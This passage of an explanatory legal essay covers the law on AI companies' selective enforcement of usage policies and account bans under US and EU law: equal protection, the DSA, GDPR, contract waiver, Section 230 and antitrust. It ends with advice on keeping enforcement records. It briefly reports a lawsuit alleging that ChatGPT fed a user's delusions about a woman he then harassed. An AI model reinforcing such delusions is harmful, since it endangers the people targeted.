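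In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an equal protection claim by a property owner who said the government had singled her out for worse treatment without a rational basis. The Court narrowed this kind of claim in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), ruling that public employees could not bring it against their employers. Olech's case had a clear standard, since the village had asked other property owners for a 15-foot easement and asked her for 33 feet, whereas some decisions depend on many judgments about an individual. The Court gave the example of an officer who stops one speeding driver on a busy road. The driver has no claim just because others were speeding too, but would have one if the officer chose them because of race. A regulator choosing its next case from a long list is in much the same position as the officer.

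Challengers have a better chance when an agency reveals its motive. In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's safety rules. Anthropic sued, alleging that the government had violated the company's right to free speech and exceeded the government's powers under supply-chain law, according to Michigan Public (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Judge Calls US Government Ban on Anthropic AI ‘Troubling’* (2026) reports that US District Judge Rita Lin said at a hearing, without issuing a ruling, that the measure didn't seem tailored to officials' stated security concern.

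### Public authorities in the EU

EU law also lets regulators choose their cases. In *Automec* (1992), an EU court held that the European Commission need not investigate every complaint about anti-competitive conduct. But the Commission must examine each complaint carefully and give reasons for any it rejects.

The principle of equal treatment requires a regulator to treat comparable cases alike unless it has an objective reason not to. Proportionality requires its measures to suit their purpose and go no further than necessary. A fine that would be lawful for a large bank could be disproportionate for a small lender that made the same mistake, and a regulator shouldn't shut down a service if a less severe correction would work.

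Neither principle lets a violator avoid enforcement by showing that others escaped it. Lawyers say that nobody can claim equality in illegality. In the *Wood Pulp* competition case (1993), the EU Court of Justice said that a firm that has broken the law can't avoid a penalty on the ground that the Commission did not fine another firm. In *Rank Group* (2011), a gambling company had paid tax on its machines while the British authorities wrongly treated similar machines as exempt. The court held that the company couldn't use that mistake to reclaim its own tax.

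The rule doesn't protect a regulator that ignores its own published criteria. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the court held that an authority that publishes guidelines limits its own discretion and must justify any departure from them. A regulator that published an enforcement queue would therefore need a good reason to skip a firm near the front.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

These constitutional limits do not bind an AI company directly, because it is not a government. In the EU, though, the DSA gives users some similar protections, depending on what the service does with their content.

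| Article | Services covered | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All online intermediaries | Explain restrictions in plain language, including the use of automated tools, and enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately |
| 17 | Services that store content for users | Give the user specific reasons for a restriction or ban, say whether software was involved, and explain how to object |
| 20 | Platforms that make users' content public, except small firms | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and don't leave the decision to software alone |
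| 21 | The same platforms | Take part in good faith if the user goes to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding |
| 23 | The same platforms | After a warning, suspend for a reasonable time users who frequently post manifestly illegal content |

Article 14 does not require a company to catch every violator, but it probably rules out sparing an account because of what its owner pays, since payment has nothing to do with the violation. Article 17 has an exception for deceptive commercial content in high volumes, which could cover some spam operations. Article 23 concerns illegal content, not breaches of a company's own rules. A company can still ban someone for breaching its usage policy, but it must comply with Article 14 and, where it stores the user's content, Article 17.

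These duties fit some AI features better than others. When a builder publishes a custom GPT in OpenAI's store, OpenAI makes a user's content public, much as a social network does. OpenAI lists separate controls for its store, shared content, forums and search results, and a feed where users can publish. A private conversation is harder to classify. The user supplies the prompts and the company stores them, but the company's own model writes the replies, and nobody else sees the conversation. Lawyers could argue that Article 17 applies to private conversations, but Articles 20, 21 and 23 almost certainly don't.

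Anthropic takes the position that the EU's Digital Services Act applies to only some aspects of Claude.ai, and its report under the act, for May to December 2025, covers only those. The report's overview doesn't list them, but search is presumably one, because it mentions that Anthropic's search provider blocks web addresses at the company's direction. Anthropic also notes that the EU's reporting template doesn't always suit a service like its own. Outsiders therefore can't use the report to judge whether Anthropic enforces its usage policy consistently across all its products.

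Where Article 17 applies, a company has to give reasons, so OpenAI's general statement that it "may" give them would not be enough by itself. Vague rules also make it harder to show that enforcement is objective, because reviewers who have to guess what a rule means will probably treat similar users differently. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They found large differences in the level of detail, and sometimes struggled to work out which of Google's rules applied to which product.

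Companies that breach the EU's Digital Services Act face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Regulators have begun to look at appeals as well as illegal content. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain themselves or attach evidence when they appealed.

### Business customers, consumers and automated bans

The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and business users covers marketplaces where businesses sell to consumers. A store for paid AI apps could qualify, but a company that only buys access to a model probably can't rely on the regulation. A marketplace must generally give a business 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending the service entirely, though it can act faster against repeated violations. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

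Companies that buy access for their staff therefore depend mostly on their contracts. According to *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous post by alpinisme, about 70 people at an agricultural technology company lost their Claude accounts on the same day. The emails invited each person to appeal individually, and the company's administrators had received no warning. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a blog post, relays a TechCrunch report of another company-wide suspension, which lasted about 15 hours. Neither post gives the cause of the suspension it describes. A business customer could ask for a clause requiring notice to its administrators.

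Consumers have stronger rights. EU law makes a standard term unenforceable if it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied similar rules to Facebook in 2021. It said Facebook could forbid lawful speech, but had to commit in its terms to telling users before suspending their accounts, giving a reason and reconsidering after hearing their reply.

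Data protection law also limits automated bans. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally object to a decision that software makes alone if it affects them significantly. Companies can still make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but must then offer human review. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court applied this rule to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud, finding that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in the decisions.

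Another Amsterdam case involved several of these rules. X had limited the visibility of Danny Mekić, a paying user, after its software wrongly linked one of his posts to child abuse material. In July 2024, the court found that X had broken the DSA by not giving him proper reasons, and that X couldn't rely on a term letting it restrict a paid service whenever it liked. A freelancer who pays for an AI subscription could make a similar argument, but someone who loses a free account opened that morning would find it harder to show a significant effect.

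### Contracts and waiver in the United States

American users depend much more on the contract, which usually favours the company. OpenAI's terms, for instance, let it close an account for any breach. California courts expect a company to use such discretion in good faith, but they won't normally let that duty override a right the contract clearly grants. Proving that thousands of others broke the same rule therefore does very little to help a user's case.

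A company that tolerates violations for a long time can weaken its legal position. Under the doctrine of waiver, a party that knowingly gives up a contractual right can lose it. A customer may also argue that they relied on the company's conduct, for example by building a product around a tool the company had allowed for a year. OpenAI reserves the right to enforce a rule later. Such clauses help, but in many states a court can find that a company waived the clause itself by its conduct.

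Marketing can create the same problem. Davidson and colleagues point out that under OpenAI's terms, its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions, yet the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The terms and the product may be compatible, because a user can ask about health without seeking a diagnosis. But OpenAI would have more trouble banning someone over a health question than over a fake review.

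A company can usually restore a neglected rule by giving reasonable notice of the date enforcement will begin. The notice should say that the company's earlier silence was not permission, and the change should apply to future conduct. Anthropic's sudden block on outside tools left it open to the complaint that customers had relied on its earlier practice. A month's notice would have removed most of the basis for that complaint.

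Milder penalties carry contract risks too. In 2026, a customer, Karl Kahn, sued Anthropic, claiming that its $100 and $200 plans provided far less use than advertised, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. Two users of Perplexity, an AI search company, also sued, alleging that it had cut services mid-subscription without notice (Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). Although neither case concerns punishment, a company that slows a paying violator's account without explaining why could face the same claim, so its terms should list slower service as a possible sanction.

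### Section 230 and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. Courts have often used it to dismiss lawsuits over closed accounts. In 2021, a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit by Meghan Murphy, a writer whom Twitter had banned for posts about transgender people. She argued that Twitter had changed its rule without notice and applied it to her old posts. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims, including breach of contract, and noted that the terms let Twitter close accounts for any reason.

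Section 230's protection has limits. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed users to sue Meta for breaking its promise to act against fraudulent advertisements. If an AI company promises users a warning before any ban, a user banned without one could make a similar argument. The protection also covers only content from someone else. That includes what a user typed, but courts may not extend the protection to a ban based on what the company's model wrote in reply.

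In February 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how technology companies ban users or limit their access because of their speech or affiliations. The FTC raised concerns about unpredictable procedures and the lack of appeals. The inquiry creates no new legal duties, but the FTC can already act against deceptive practices. A company that says it treats all customers alike while quietly exempting the largest ones would risk a deception claim, even if its contracts allowed every ban.

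A US federal civil rights statute also forbids racial discrimination in making and enforcing contracts, but the claimant must prove that race caused the treatment. Unequal results from a classifier would usually not be enough, much as in Wayte's case.

### Banning a competitor

Some usage rules protect the company's own products, such as Anthropic's limits on outside coding tools and both companies' bans on training rival models. A competitor that loses access may claim the rule is a pretext. US antitrust law generally lets a firm choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. In 2021, a federal judge held that Facebook's general policy of denying competing apps access to its platform was not in itself illegal.

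Section 230 may not protect a company whose real aim was to hurt a competitor. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a security company had labelled a rival's programs as potentially unwanted, so its software blocked them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 doesn't protect blocking a rival for anti-competitive reasons.

EU law is stricter towards dominant firms. In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the other company could do business without access, provided the dominant firm designed its platform for others to use. A model that thousands of firms build on could meet that condition, but a claimant would first have to prove that the AI company was dominant.

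Companies face more antitrust risk when they enforce jointly than when they act alone. On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action in California accusing four AI companies of illegally agreeing to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Competitors who agreed to refuse the same customer could face a similar antitrust claim, though this case isn't about bans. Companies can share technical evidence of fraud more safely if each decides for itself whom to ban.

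### Lawsuits over accounts left open

Companies also face lawsuits for enforcing too little. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She alleges that OpenAI knew he was dangerous and had previously deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). If so, its own flag would be evidence against it, because a company that detects a serious threat and leaves it in a queue is in a worse legal position than one that never noticed.

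Customers sometimes lose access to a model because of a government order. Legion, a company that lost the use of an Anthropic model after a US government directive in June 2026, described the harm as "existential" and sued the government, not Anthropic (The Next Web (2026)). An AI company that suspends access under a government order should record that it was following one, so that customers don't mistake the suspension for its own enforcement.

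### Records that make a campaign defensible

Anyone who challenges a selective campaign will try to show that the enforcer had no consistent reason for its choices. The best protection is a file that staff build as they go, because explanations they write after a complaint look like excuses. It should contain:

- The rule and the selection criteria, in writing and with a date before the first case. San Francisco's supervisors had no criteria at all, so nothing but their own wishes explained whom they refused. If the criteria change, the enforcer should keep the old version and note why it changed.
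- The reasons for the order. For the campaign against fake reviews, a page would do, with the estimated harm, the hours available and the alternatives that staff rejected. If a competitor or a public critic is in the first group, someone outside the sales and communications teams should confirm that the criteria alone put them there.
- Evidence of consistent application. This means logging the cases that staff decided not to pursue as well as those they did, with a reason for each. Every month, a second reviewer could recheck 50 cases without knowing who the customers are or what they pay.
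- The notice, the customer's reply, the evidence and the name of the person who decided. If software flagged the account, the file should also identify the version.
- A date for review. After three batches, for example, a named manager could compare the violation rate with the starting estimate, check the error rates for each language, and decide whether to continue, change the order or stop.

Staff who foresee that an enforcement campaign will fall heavily on one group should record that, along with why they went ahead and what they did to limit the effect. They may worry that such candid records will help a challenger. In Wayte's case, he used a Justice Department memo predicting that the men the department prosecuted would probably be vocal opponents of registration. The Court held that the memo showed only that officials knew about this effect, not that they wanted it. Case files contain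 personal data, so each also needs a deletion date that falls after the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed.
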